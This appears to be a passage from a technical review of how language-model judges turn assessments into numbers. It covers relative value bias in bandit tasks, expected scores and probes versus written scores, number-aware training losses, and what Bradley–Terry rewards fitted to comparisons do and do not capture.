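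Stewart and colleagues proposed that people in this task judge how far the current stimulus differs from the previous one and add that difference to the previous correct answer, without keeping a long-term record of absolute magnitudes. If the last tone was number 4 and the new one sounds two steps higher, the answer is 6. Errors in experiments depend on the sequence, as this account would predict. Answers shift towards the previous stimulus and away from earlier ones.

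On this account, even an absolute judgement starts from a comparison, but the listener also needs the previous answer and the size of a step. Stewart and Matthews (2009), in *Relative judgment and knowledge of the category structure*, add that when the stimuli are unevenly spaced, the listener needs long-term knowledge of how the categories are laid out.

Psychologists still disagree about what causes the gap between telling two stimuli apart and naming one of them, though the gap itself is better established than any explanation of it. *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, Stewart's reply to critics, acknowledges that the theory underestimates people's accuracy after a large jump between stimuli. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* presents two further experiments as evidence against relative judgement in this task.

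It is unproven that language models show the gap for the same reasons. Stewart and colleagues' listeners heard a sequence of tones and usually learned the right answer after each. A judge that receives one answer per call has no previous item and gets no correction, so this mechanism can't operate from one call to the next. It is also unclear whether a model has anything like a generous mood. Yagubyan's repeated scores show how much two small judges vary, but not whether a judge that scores one answer generously scores another just as generously in the same call. Measuring *r* would require putting both answers in one prompt.

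There is some evidence that language models represent magnitudes in a human-like way. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues asked models how similar pairs of years were. In the larger models, perceived distances shrank logarithmically as the years moved away from a reference point, as they do in human perception. This supports part of the analogy, although the study tested similarity between dates rather than the quality of answers.

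### Slot machines and relative value

*Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) tested whether models judge outcomes by their size or by how they compare with the alternatives. In its bandit task, a model chose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payoffs. The eight machines were in four fixed pairs, with average payoffs of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. After 20 rounds, the model had to choose between machines from different pairs, with all the earlier payoffs still in the prompt.

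When OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had to choose between the $18 machine, which had usually beaten its partner, and the $21 machine, which had usually lost to its own, it chose the better-paying $21 machine only 17% of the time. It usually chose correctly when the gap was $15. The table gives the share of correct choices for the three pairs of this kind with a $3 gap.

| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 2 70B |
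|---|---|---|
| Lists past payoffs | 13–17% | 47–53% |
| Also asks for feelings about each machine, from 1 to 7 | 20–30% | 57–63% |
| Also asks for the expected payoff in dollars | 80–100% | 80–93% |
| States how much more or less each machine paid than its partner | 3% | 10–17% |
| Lists each payoff on a separate line, without round numbers | 80–87% | 43–53% |

The second and third rows show that the choice of unit can affect the bias. Asking the model for dollar estimates before it chose largely removed the bias, but asking it to rate feelings had little effect. Both prompts asked for two numbers, so the extra step alone can't explain the difference. The ratings of feelings were themselves higher for machines that had beaten their partners.

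This result also limits the case for comparisons. Choosing between two machines is a comparison, and GPT-4 Turbo got it wrong until it wrote down dollar amounts. When a task has a meaningful unit and the prompt contains the data, asking for numbers first can improve the choice.

*Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025) reports 1,200 simulations with four models and five tasks. Spelling out the difference between the payoffs in each round raised the accuracy of choices within the original pairs from 75% to 82%, but lowered accuracy on choices between all possible pairs from 77% to 73%. The models showed a significant relative bias in two of the five tasks when given the plain list of payoffs, and in four when the differences were spelled out.

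Hayes and colleagues described the models' behaviour with a formula for the subjective value of a payoff:

*v* = (1 − ω)*x*<sub>abs</sub> + ω*x*<sub>rel</sub>

Here *x*<sub>abs</sub> is the payoff's position between the lowest and highest payoffs seen so far, *x*<sub>rel</sub> is its position within the current round, and ω is the weight of the relative part. Both positions run from 0 to 1. In the eight-machine task, average payoffs run from $15 to $36. The $18 machine has an *x*<sub>abs</sub> of 0.14 and an *x*<sub>rel</sub> of 1, while the $21 machine has an *x*<sub>abs</sub> of 0.29 and an *x*<sub>rel</sub> of 0. The $18 machine therefore gets the higher value when ω exceeds 0.125. To overtake the $33 machine, it would need an ω above 0.42.

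The fitted ω averaged 0.11 when the prompt simply listed the payoffs and 0.26 when it spelled out the differences. Some cases were stronger than these averages suggest. With the differences spelled out, three of the four models strongly preferred the $18 machine to the $33 one.

The models could also favour a machine because it won often, even if it won by little. The earlier version, *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024), lists a pair in which one machine always paid $26 and the other paid $27 in 80% of rounds and $12 otherwise. The second machine wins most rounds by a dollar but averages only $24. In the task that included this pair, the models tended to prefer machines that won most of the time, as people do. A count of wins records which machine paid more in each round, but not the amounts.

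GPT-4 had both the highest accuracy of the four models on the new pairs and the strongest relative bias. In a smaller version with two pairs of machines, GPT-4 chose the $21 machine over the $18 one in just one of 57 runs. Gemma 7B, a model without chat training, also showed a strong bias when the prompt spelled out the differences, so human feedback during training can't be the only cause.

The source of the bias is unclear. A model may reproduce preferences that people express in its training text. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) supports this possibility with an experiment in which models valued one currency more because people preferred it, although the prompt described the two as objectively equal. Similar choices can have different causes. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found that models resembled people in their overall choices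 but relied much more on recent outcomes.

No one appears to have directly replicated the slot-machine experiments with newer models. Later bandit studies tested other influences. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model turned a slight initial lean towards one of two equally good options into a rigid preference. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), changing only the names of the options could move a model's choices from nearly the best possible to nearly the worst. Neither effect can explain the relative bias on its own, because Hayes and colleagues assigned letters to the machines at random and shuffled their order.

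*LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports the closest recent test, which made 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview using gambles with stated odds and prizes. The models tended to choose the gamble with the better chance of a modest prize, but when they had to set selling prices, they put the higher price on the one with a small chance of a large prize. A judge can therefore rank two options one way when it chooses and the opposite way when it gives numbers, even when the unit is dollars.

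## What goes wrong when a judgement is written as digits, and can it be repaired?

Direct scores may be weak partly because the judge has to turn its assessment into digits in the last step. The model assigns a probability to every score it could write, and writing a single score discards most of this information. Researchers have recovered some of it by averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, or by reading a score from the model's internal state. Both methods usually put more pairs in the right order but do much less to bring the scores closer to human ratings.

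### From internal state to written score

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers called activations, and a final step turns the last of these lists into a probability for every token. Activations vary continuously, so a judge could in principle represent an answer as slightly better than a 7. But it has to write its score in tokens, which are poorly suited to representing numbers.

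In an example from *Estimating Numbers without Regression* (2023), a common tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, splits 799 into "79" and "9". Neither piece appears in "800", so the tokens don't show that $799 and $800 are a dollar apart. Other models use single digits and predict each one from the digits before it, a procedure that *DEL* (2026) sets out to improve. Suppose one of these models scores an answer out of 100 and gives 80 a probability of 0.40, 72 a probability of 0.35 and 71 a probability of 0.25. Software that always takes the most likely token starts with a 7, because the scores in the seventies have a combined probability of 0.60. It then writes 72, although 80 was the most likely score.

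The usual training loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, also doesn't depend on how far a wrong digit is from the correct one. It is called cross-entropy and equals −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the correct digit is 7, the loss is 0.69 whether the model splits its probability evenly between 7 and 8 or between 7 and 2.

A model can still learn that 8 is close to 7, but only from examples, because the loss contains no information about which digits are close. If people who grade similar answers sometimes give a 7 and sometimes an 8, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those frequencies.

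Choosing a single token loses more information. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.40 to a score of 8, 0.35 to 7 and 0.25 to 3. If the software always takes the most likely token, it writes 8. The expected score, which weights each possible score by its probability, is 0.40 × 8 + 0.35 × 7 + 0.25 × 3 = 6.4. Anyone who sees only the 8 can't tell that the judge gave a probability of 0.25 to a score of 3.

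*Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) points out that the best number to report depends on how error is measured. The most likely score is best if only an exact match counts, the median for absolute error, and the average for squared error. The table applies this to the example, assuming the judge's probabilities are correct.

| Score reported | Chance of an exact match | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
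|---|---|---|---|
| 8, the likeliest | 40% | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| 7, the median | 35% | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| 6.4, the average | 0% | 1.7 | 4.0 |

The expected score can also distinguish between answers with the same written score. If a second answer has probabilities of 0.50 for 8, 0.40 for 7 and 0.10 for 3, its written score is also 8, but its expected score is 7.1.

Ties of this kind are common because judges use only a small part of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 open models score the preferred and the rejected answer to each of 5,000 prompts, ten times each. On a scale from 1 to 10, preferred answers often averaged above 8. Two of the strongest judges, Qwen2.5 and Selene-1, gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. Scores also varied between attempts. The most stable judges gave their most common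 score 70% to 80% of the time, and the least stable only 40% to 50%. When good and bad answers are barely a point apart, a change of one point can erase the difference between them.

The researchers suspect that most answers look strong when a judge sees them alone. If so, the high scores have little to do with digits or tokens, and changing how the score is read out would not lower them.

### Averaging over the possible scores

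Researchers can compute an expected score from the token probabilities, or estimate it by sampling several scores and averaging them. Lukasik and colleagues sampled 16 scores per item from models in Google's PaLM 2 family. In one task, the models rated how similar two sentences were in meaning, from 0 to 5. The table compares the most likely score with the average. Error is the square root of the mean squared error, and ordering measures how well the scores rank pairs of items, where 1 is perfect.

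| Model size | Error, likeliest score | Error, average | Ordering, likeliest score | Ordering, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1.078 | 1.028 | 0.797 | 0.889 |
| Small | 0.685 | 0.649 | 0.895 | 0.953 |
| Large | 0.628 | 0.610 | 0.905 | 0.961 |

For the large model, averaging reduced the error by only 3%, but it closed more than half of the gap to perfect ordering. The average takes many more values than a written score, so breaking ties probably accounts for much of the gain in ordering.

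On a second task, predicting the star rating of Amazon reviews, the researchers used the median because they were measuring absolute error. The gain was about 5% for the small model and 1% for the large one. Larger models generally benefited less, and they sometimes concentrated more of their probability on one score. The method of averaging also mattered. With FLAN-T5, another family of Google models, the researchers tried using the models' probabilities for 11 evenly spaced scores instead of drawing samples. For the largest FLAN-T5 model, this raised the error from 0.713 to 0.741, while sampling lowered it to 0.676.

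Those tasks had numerical ratings as targets. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested judges on pairs of chatbot answers, where the aim was to score the preferred answer higher. The tests used four judges, scales from 1 to 9, and prompts with and without a request to explain the score first. Across all settings, which included comparisons, the average beat the most likely reply in 92 of 120 cases.

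The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs, with ties counted as half right. The scores are from prompts without an explanation. For comparisons, the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities.

| Judge | Written score | Expected score | Comparison | Comparison after an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 90.5% | 88.6% |
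| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 68.6% | 74.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 59.1% | 63.9% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 48.8% | 69.7% |

Averaging gained GPT-4o four points and the smaller judges seven to nine. All three smaller judges did better with expected scores than with comparisons. Wang, Zhang and Choi think that comparing two long answers in one prompt takes a more capable model. Whether these small judges were better at comparing than scoring depended on how the researchers read the score, which limits the general claim that language models are better at comparing.

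Breaking ties accounts for nearly all of the gain. GPT-4o's written scores tied on 17% of pairs, and on those pairs its expected scores were right 72% of the time. A coin toss would be right on half of them, so using the expected scores should add 0.17 × 22, or 3.7 points. The measured gain was 4.0. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 of its 7.1 points. When the written scores differed, they were about as accurate as the expected scores.

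Averaging helped less when the judge explained itself first, gaining Llama only 3.1 points, compared with 7.1 without an explanation. Once the judge has written its reasons, it puts nearly all of its probability on the score that fits them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's possible scores was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. Models with built-in reasoning may have the same problem, since they also write at length before giving a score. Sampling several explanations might restore some of the spread, although averaging repeated scores helped GPT-5 only slightly in Landesberg's trial.

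The same experiment also tests whether two scores written in the same reply are as reliable as a comparison, as they are in the invented model of a judge whose generosity changes from call to call. The MT-Bench results support this idea. GPT-4o was 86.8% accurate when it scored both answers in one prompt, 83.2% when it scored them separately and 85.9% when it compared them. On RewardBench, however, scoring both answers together reached only 87.6%, slightly less than separate scores and three points less than comparisons, so the comparison itself must have added something there beyond seeing both answers.

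### Reading a rating from the activations

A model computes its token probabilities from its activations, so researchers can also look for a rating in the activations themselves. Girrbach and colleagues did this with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fitted weight and adds up the results. They took the activations at the point where the judge was about to write its rating, and fitted the weights so that preferred answers got higher values than rejected ones. They also tried expected scores, and a simpler method in which they asked the judge whether an answer was good and used the probability of "yes" as the rating.

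The table shows how often each method gave the preferred answer the higher rating, averaged over ten test sets. The written scores were on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers broke ties at random.

| Judge | Written score | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Phi-4 14B | 74% | 80% | 76% | 79–80% |
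| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66% | failed | failed | 73% |

Probes were more accurate than written scores for all three judges tested, and they helped most when the token probabilities were not useful. Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging, did not follow the prompts for expected scores and yes-or-no answers, but its activations still contained usable information about quality.

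Qwen3's expected scores were worse than its written ones. The researchers attribute this to poorly calibrated probabilities, which don't match how likely each score is. Tokenisation may also have contributed, because the method reads only the next token and Qwen's tokeniser splits 10 into a 1 and a 0. A judge about to write 10 would appear to be giving a 1, which would place the best answers at the bottom. The scale from 1 to 9 that Wang, Zhang and Choi used avoids this problem.

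A probe also has an advantage over a written score because researchers train it on pairs with known winners, and some of its accuracy may come from that training. If a probe beats the written score, this shows that the activations contain information related to quality, but it doesn't show that the judge would have used it.

Better ordering did not bring better estimates of size. On seven other sets of ratings, from people or GPT-4, the average correlation with the reference ratings was 0.61 for Llama's written scores and 0.60 for its expected scores. For Phi-4 both were 0.59, while its probes reached only 0.46 to 0.47. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that training a probe to separate good answers from bad pushes its values towards the two extremes. The test also somewhat favoured written scores, because the reference ratings used a similar whole-number scale.

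Latent ratings could still help in choosing among many answers. In a test with 22 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, replacing Llama's written scores with expected scores raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.30 to 0.45. For Qwen3, a probe raised it from 0.40 to 0.46. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, produced the reference ranking, so these figures measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

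Developers can also train the model to output a number directly, without writing text. *RELISH* (2026) reviews methods that do this by attaching a small network to a language model's internal representations. Reward models that compute a number in their last layer work this way. However, the network needs labelled training examples, and its numbers can be no better than those labels.

### Training with a sense of distance

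Another repair is to change the loss. Zausinger and colleagues (2025), in *Regress, Don't Guess*, add a term called number token loss, which penalises a model according to how far its probabilities lie from the correct value. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) sets out its two versions. For a single digit with correct value *y*, and a probability *p*<sub>*j*</sub> for each digit *j*, they are

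squared version = (*y* − Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *p*<sub>*j*</sub> *j*)²

distance version = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *p*<sub>*j*</sub> |*j* − *y*|

The table shows how three models would fare when the correct digit is 7.

| Where the model puts its probability | Cross-entropy | Squared version | Distance version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half on 7, half on 8 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Half on 7, half on 2 | 0.69 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
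| Half on 5, half on 9 | infinite | 0 | 2 |

Both versions penalise a wrong digit more when it is further from the right one. But when the right digit is 7, the squared version can give a loss of zero to a model that only ever predicts 5 or 9, because they average to 7. The method prevents this by adding the term to cross-entropy, and the distance version doesn't have the problem.

Longer numbers are harder because the loss is calculated one token at a time. If the correct score is 79 and each digit is a separate token, a tendency to write 80 and a tendency to write 89 both appear as an 8 in the tens place, so they get the same penalty even though 89 is ten times as far off.

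Zausinger and colleagues report improvements in models with up to three billion parameters. *HouseholdBench* (2026) tests fine-tuned models on predicting households' economic behaviour. Adding the number token loss gave better predictions of amounts and probabilities than ordinary fine-tuning, and took about 1% more computation.

Training can also target the expected score directly. Averaging at the end may not help much if training never rewarded a good average. *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Lukasik, Meng and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains the model to reduce the squared error of its expected score. *TRACT* (2025) extends this approach to judges that reason before they score.

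Ordinary training can still produce accurate digits. Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, compared two small networks that received the same features of a problem. One computed its prediction directly as a number, and the other wrote it digit by digit after training with plain cross-entropy. On artificial functions with five inputs, the rank correlation with the true values was 0.896 for digits and 0.891 for direct numbers. With 20 inputs, it was 0.861 for digits and 0.868 for direct numbers. On real datasets with up to 10,000 training examples, the network that wrote digits did better on most tasks.

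Writing a number as digits can even reduce the training data a network needs. To choose directly among 1,000 values, the network needs 1,000 outputs and enough examples of each value. To write the same values as three digits, it needs only ten outputs, used three times. Song and Bahri found that choosing directly among many values worked worse than writing digits on the great majority of real datasets.

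When a number is written as digits, an error in some digits changes it far more than an error in others. *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) describes a model that predicts numerical properties of code and writes each number as a sign, a power of ten and a few digits, so 72.5 becomes 725 × 10<sup>−1</sup>. If the model gets the sign of the exponent wrong, the result is 7,250. One such error in 100 samples would raise the average from 72.5 to about 144, while the median would stay at 72.5. Song and Bahri reduced the damage by training the network to write the same number several times and taking a majority vote on each digit.

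These results weaken the idea that digits are the main obstacle, but Song and Bahri acknowledge that they come from close to ideal conditions. Their network used one token per digit, could write only valid numbers, and produced no other text. It also had thousands of examples with measured answers. A judge of chatbot replies doesn't have these, because no instrument measures how good a reply is on a scale from 1 to 10.

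### Rubrics, examples and finer scales

Changing the prompt is easier than changing the model. The most obvious change is to use a finer scale, which makes ties less likely. Whether this helps depends on how small a difference the judge can detect. The table illustrates this with two of Girrbach and colleagues' judges, showing how well their written scores agreed with GPT-4's preferences.

| Judge and scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Preferred answer lower |
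|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

With ten levels instead of five, Llama's ties fell by 15.4 points, and 11.1 of those points became correct judgements. InternLM's ties fell by 35.2 points, split almost equally between correct and incorrect judgements. The finer scale let Llama express distinctions it could already make, but it resolved InternLM's ties no better than chance.

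Beyond a certain point, a finer scale doesn't help even a good judge. When Wang, Zhang and Choi extended the scale from 9 levels to 99, GPT-4o's written scores tied on 20% of pairs instead of 17%, and their accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. Like GPT-5 in Landesberg's test, GPT-4o evidently kept writing the same few scores. The finer scale did reduce ties when the researchers averaged the possible scores and rounded the result, which tied on only 3% of pairs with 99 levels.

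Asking for degrees of preference in a comparison has a similar drawback. When Llama 3.1 8B could only pick the better answer, it was right on 74.2% of RewardBench pairs. With five options, from much better to much worse, its accuracy fell to 70.0%.

A rubric defines the levels, and worked examples, or anchors, illustrate them. In one test, *From Words to Numbers* (2024) gave each of a few random symbols a hidden value between 1 and 26 and computed the correct outputs by a fixed rule, a weighted sum of those values. Given worked examples in the prompt, general-purpose language models predicted the outputs for new combinations better than unsupervised baselines did. The models had no access to the values beforehand, so the examples must have supplied the scale.

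Examples help less when the standard is harder to infer. A few real cases improved the predictions about health-app users in Albers and colleagues' study, but two marked answers made little difference in Mao and colleagues' mathematics test. Two examples can show a judge the top and bottom of a scale, but not how many points to deduct for each possible mistake.

Detailed instructions also have modest effects, at least for comparisons. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) gave Google's PaLM 2 either a short question or the kind of guidance that human raters receive. The guidance raised agreement with people from 76.1% to 77.4% for summaries, and changed it by less than a percentage point for helpful and harmless chatbot replies. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed prompt lowered agreement on summaries to 69.8%. The researchers didn't repeat these tests with direct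 scores, where guidance could matter more because the judge also has to know what each number means.

### A model trained on expected scores

Lee and colleagues also ran the experiment that is hardest to reconcile with a general advantage for comparisons. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) usually trains a chatbot with a reward function fitted to comparisons. In their variant, direct RLAIF, the judge scores each new answer during training, without a fitted reward function.

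The prompt called for a score from 1 (an awful summary) to 10 (a perfect one) and didn't describe the scores in between. The reward was the expected score, calculated from the probabilities of the ten possible scores and rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

The main test was summarising Reddit posts. The smallest judge, PaLM 2 XS, supplied either comparisons or expected scores, and the model in training was the same size. Human evaluators then ranked the trained models' summaries against those of the model before reinforcement learning. The trained models wrote longer summaries, which can impress evaluators, so the researchers also estimated the results for summaries of equal length.

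| Source of the reward | Preferred to the original model | At equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons by PaLM 2 XS | 68% | 59% |
| Expected scores by PaLM 2 XS | 74% | 65% |
| Comparisons by the much larger PaLM 2 L | 71% | 59% |

Of the two models trained with the small judge, evaluators preferred the summaries of the one trained on expected scores 60% of the time, or 56% at equal length. For helpful chatbot replies, evaluators preferred the model trained on the small judge's expected scores to the original model 66% of the time. The figure for the model trained on the large judge's comparisons was 63%, but the researchers did not test the small judge's comparisons on this task.

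This result is substantial because human evaluators judged the quality of the trained model. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the judgement's form. The reward function was fitted to comparisons of answers that the model wrote before training. As training changes the model's answers, they become less like the ones the reward function was fitted to, and its rewards become less reliable. The judge in direct RLAIF isn't fitted to such comparisons and can score new kinds of answers as they appear. Lee and colleagues consider this difference a likely reason for the improvement, along with the information lost when a reward function imitates a judge.

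The small judge was also bad at comparisons. It agreed with people on 62.7% of summary pairs, against 78.0% for the large judge, and it chose the same position 56% of the time when the two summaries were swapped. Scoring one summary at a time avoids this position bias. This explanation fits the small judges tested by Wang, Zhang and Choi, which also did better with expected scores than with comparisons.

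Lee and colleagues didn't train a model on written scores, so it is unclear how much the averaging contributed. It would also have been useful to test a reward function fitted to expected scores, because it would have been just as liable to go out of date as the one fitted to comparisons. The experiment does show that direct scores can work well as a reward. Agents in the earlier games and robot tasks may have learned less from scores partly because of how researchers read them out.

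### How much of the weakness is format?

Roughly half of GPT-4o's disadvantage in scoring answers rather than comparing them came from reducing its probabilities to one written number. On RewardBench, without explanations, its most likely replies were right 84.0% of the time when it scored answers and 89.7% when it compared them, a gap of 5.7 points. Averaging over the probabilities in both cases reduced the gap to 2.5 points. On MT-Bench, averaging reduced the gap from 5.1 points to 2.7. The rest of the disadvantage remained after averaging, so it must have a different source, such as the lack of another answer to compare with.

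This estimate applies to one model from 2024 and to pairs of answers. The share will be larger for a judge with many ties that it could break correctly, and close to zero for one like InternLM, whose finer scores added as many errors as correct choices. The estimate also leaves out the errors GPT-4o still made in its most accurate format, comparisons with averaged probabilities, where its error rate on RewardBench was 9.5%. Some of those pairs may have doubtful labels. In the others, the model either didn't detect the difference or weighed it wrongly, and averaging can't correct that.

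Errors in the scale itself come mostly from missing knowledge. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (Gambashidze, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language model trained to predict people's scores for images made by older image generators. When the model judged images from newer and better generators, it gave most of them the highest score, and its choices between them were close to random. This happened even though both training and testing used expected scores, the main repair for written digits. The model had learned to give the highest score to excellent older images, so it had no higher score to give to better ones.

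Missing knowledge can also explain why Gemini marked mathematics generously, for example by giving credit for work that followed an early mistake. If Gemini assigned a high probability to giving that credit, its expected score would have been almost as high as the mark it wrote. It would have needed a marking scheme that covered such cases, or examples marked by the expert, to determine that the later work was worth nothing.

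## What do reward numbers fitted to comparisons mean?

A judge can compare two outcomes without choosing a scale, but most training methods need a number for each observation. Researchers therefore fit a reward function to the comparisons, as in *Motif* and *RL-VLM-F*, which creates a scale that the judge never used. The gaps between fitted rewards mainly reflect how predictably one item beats another, rather than how much better it is. Several methods try to recover the size of the difference by collecting more information than which item won.

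### From verdicts to numbers

With *r* for each item's fitted number, the Bradley–Terry formula is

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

If *p* is the share of comparisons that A wins, the gap that reproduces it is

*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub> = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

In the key-and-door game, if the judge prefers an open door to the key in hand 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 and the gap between their rewards is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the judge prefers the key in hand to the start, also 80% of the time, the rewards for the open door and the start are 2.77 apart. The model then predicts that the judge would prefer the open door to the start 94% of the time, at odds of 16 to 1, even if the judge never compared them. If the judge did compare them and preferred the open door only 85% of the time, no three rewards would fit all the results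 exactly, and the fitted ones would be a compromise.

The software finds the numbers by minimising the total loss over all verdicts. The loss for each verdict is −ln *P*(winner beats loser), which is 0.69 when the two numbers are equal, 0.22 when the winner is ahead by 1.39, and 1.61 when the winner is behind by 1.39. With eight verdicts for A and two for B, the total loss is lowest when A is ahead by ln 4, or about 1.39. Widening the gap reduces the loss on the eight verdicts and increases it on the two, and these effects balance at ln 4.

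Verdicts of "equal" or "neither" need their own rule. In *Motif*, Klissarov and colleagues used the loss

−ln √(*P*(A beats B) · *P*(B beats A)),

which is lowest when the two numbers are the same. This treats a tie as half a win for each side. Out of 100 comparisons, 60 wins for A, 20 for B and 20 ties count as 70 to 30, which gives a gap of 0.85. Discarding the ties, as in *RL-VLM-F*, leaves 60 to 20 and a gap of 1.10. The same judgements can therefore produce different rewards depending on how the researcher handles ties.

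### Observations the judge never saw

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts two uses of the formula. Chatbot Arena used it to rank 130 chatbots from 1.7 million comparisons. That is more than 26,000 per chatbot on average, which is plenty to estimate a separate number for each. In the data for a reward function, each answer usually appears in only one comparison, so nothing connects one pair to the next. A separate number for each old answer also wouldn't help score a new one.

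A fitted reward function avoids this problem by calculating the number from features of the observation. The simplest version is a weighted sum. Suppose it has two features, one for holding the key and one for the door being open, each equal to 1 if true and 0 if not. Fitting the function to the verdicts in the example gives both features a weight of 1.39. Any observation with the key in hand and the door open then gets 2.77, wherever the agent is standing and whether or not the judge ever saw that observation. But this function has no feature for the distance to the goal, so an agent one step from the goal gets the same reward as one still in the doorway.

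A neural network learns its own features. The one in *Motif* reads a game message character by character and returns a number, so it can score messages that were not in its training data. How well it scores them depends on whether it has learned the features that affect the judge's choices.

Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, a network fitted this way approaches the true reward, apart from an added constant. Their proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model correctly describes the verdicts, that the true reward changes smoothly with the features, and that comparisons rarely involve answers of very different quality. The last condition is needed because it is hard to estimate the size of a reward gap when the verdict is nearly certain. The reward gap grows by 0.04 when a win rate rises from 50% to 51%, but by 0.70 when it rises from 98% to 99%, so a small error in a win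 rate near 100% becomes a large error in the reward.

### What the numbers leave out

The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change its predictions. Rewards of 2.77, 1.39 and 0 fit the example as well as 12.77, 11.39 and 10. The sign of a reward therefore doesn't show whether an observation is good or bad.

This matters if a later step depends on where zero lies. In *Motif*, for example, the agent receives nothing for a message whose fitted reward falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 1, the agent gets a reward for the key and the door under the first set of rewards in the example, and also for being at the start under the second. The comparisons can't determine which set is right, so the threshold has to suit whatever zero the fitting happened to produce.

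If the judge only compares answers to the same prompt, a different constant can be added to each prompt's scores without changing the fit. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that their best reward model's scores ran from −33.50 to 2.654 on a standard test set. They warn that a score can only be interpreted relative to those of other answers to the same prompt. Comparing answers to different prompts would link the prompts' scales. Sun and colleagues tried this with simulated annotators and got better reward functions, especially when the two answers to each prompt were similar in quality. They attribute the improvement to larger differences between the compared answers, which made the annotators' judgments more accurate.

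If a judge prefers A to B every time, the comparisons don't determine how large the reward gap between them should be. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, so no finite gap minimizes it. The fitted gap therefore depends on when training stops and on any penalty the researcher puts on large values. Some language model judges come close to this case, almost always repeating their verdict when the software takes the most probable token.

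Most datasets don't contain a win rate for each pair, because they typically include only one comparison of any two answers, as Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. The network has to pool pairs that it represents similarly. If the first answer wins in 80 of 100 such pairs, the fitted gap will be near 1.39, even if the judge was certain each time and had good reasons for the other 20 verdicts. The gap then measures both how well the network's features predict the winner and how consistent the judge is.

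Consistent verdicts also don't show how much better the winner is. If outcomes A, B and C have true values of 100, 1 and 0, a reliable judge prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. The judge gives the same verdicts if the values are 3, 2 and 1, so no formula can determine from the verdicts which set of values is the true one.

Whitfill and Slocum point out that correcting an obvious spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice may both win nearly 100% of comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as about the same size. Suppose one chatbot fixes the medical advice, which is worth 100, while another improves the answers to two other prompts by 0.2 each. The second chatbot wins on two prompts out of three, although the first is far more valuable. They use cases like this to prove that no training method using only comparisons can find the best available model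 for every possible set of preferences. Their proof doesn't show how often training goes wrong in practice.

### When a gap is a difference in worth

Occasional disagreement gives some information about how much two items differ in value, because judges tend to confuse items that are close. But a researcher has to make several assumptions to turn the rate of disagreement into a difference in value.

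Sun and colleagues list the assumptions behind the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer has one fixed true value. An annotator adds a personal bias to each answer's value and picks the answer with the higher total. The difference between the two biases follows the same logistic distribution for every pair of answers. This distribution is a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution.

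The exact shape of the curve makes little difference in the example. A normal distribution gives a version of Thurstone's model, in which an 80% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.84 and A beats C 95% of the time instead of 94%. The assumption that the errors are equally large for every pair matters more. A spelling mistake is easy to spot, so annotators rarely disagree about it, and under this assumption their agreement implies a large difference in value.

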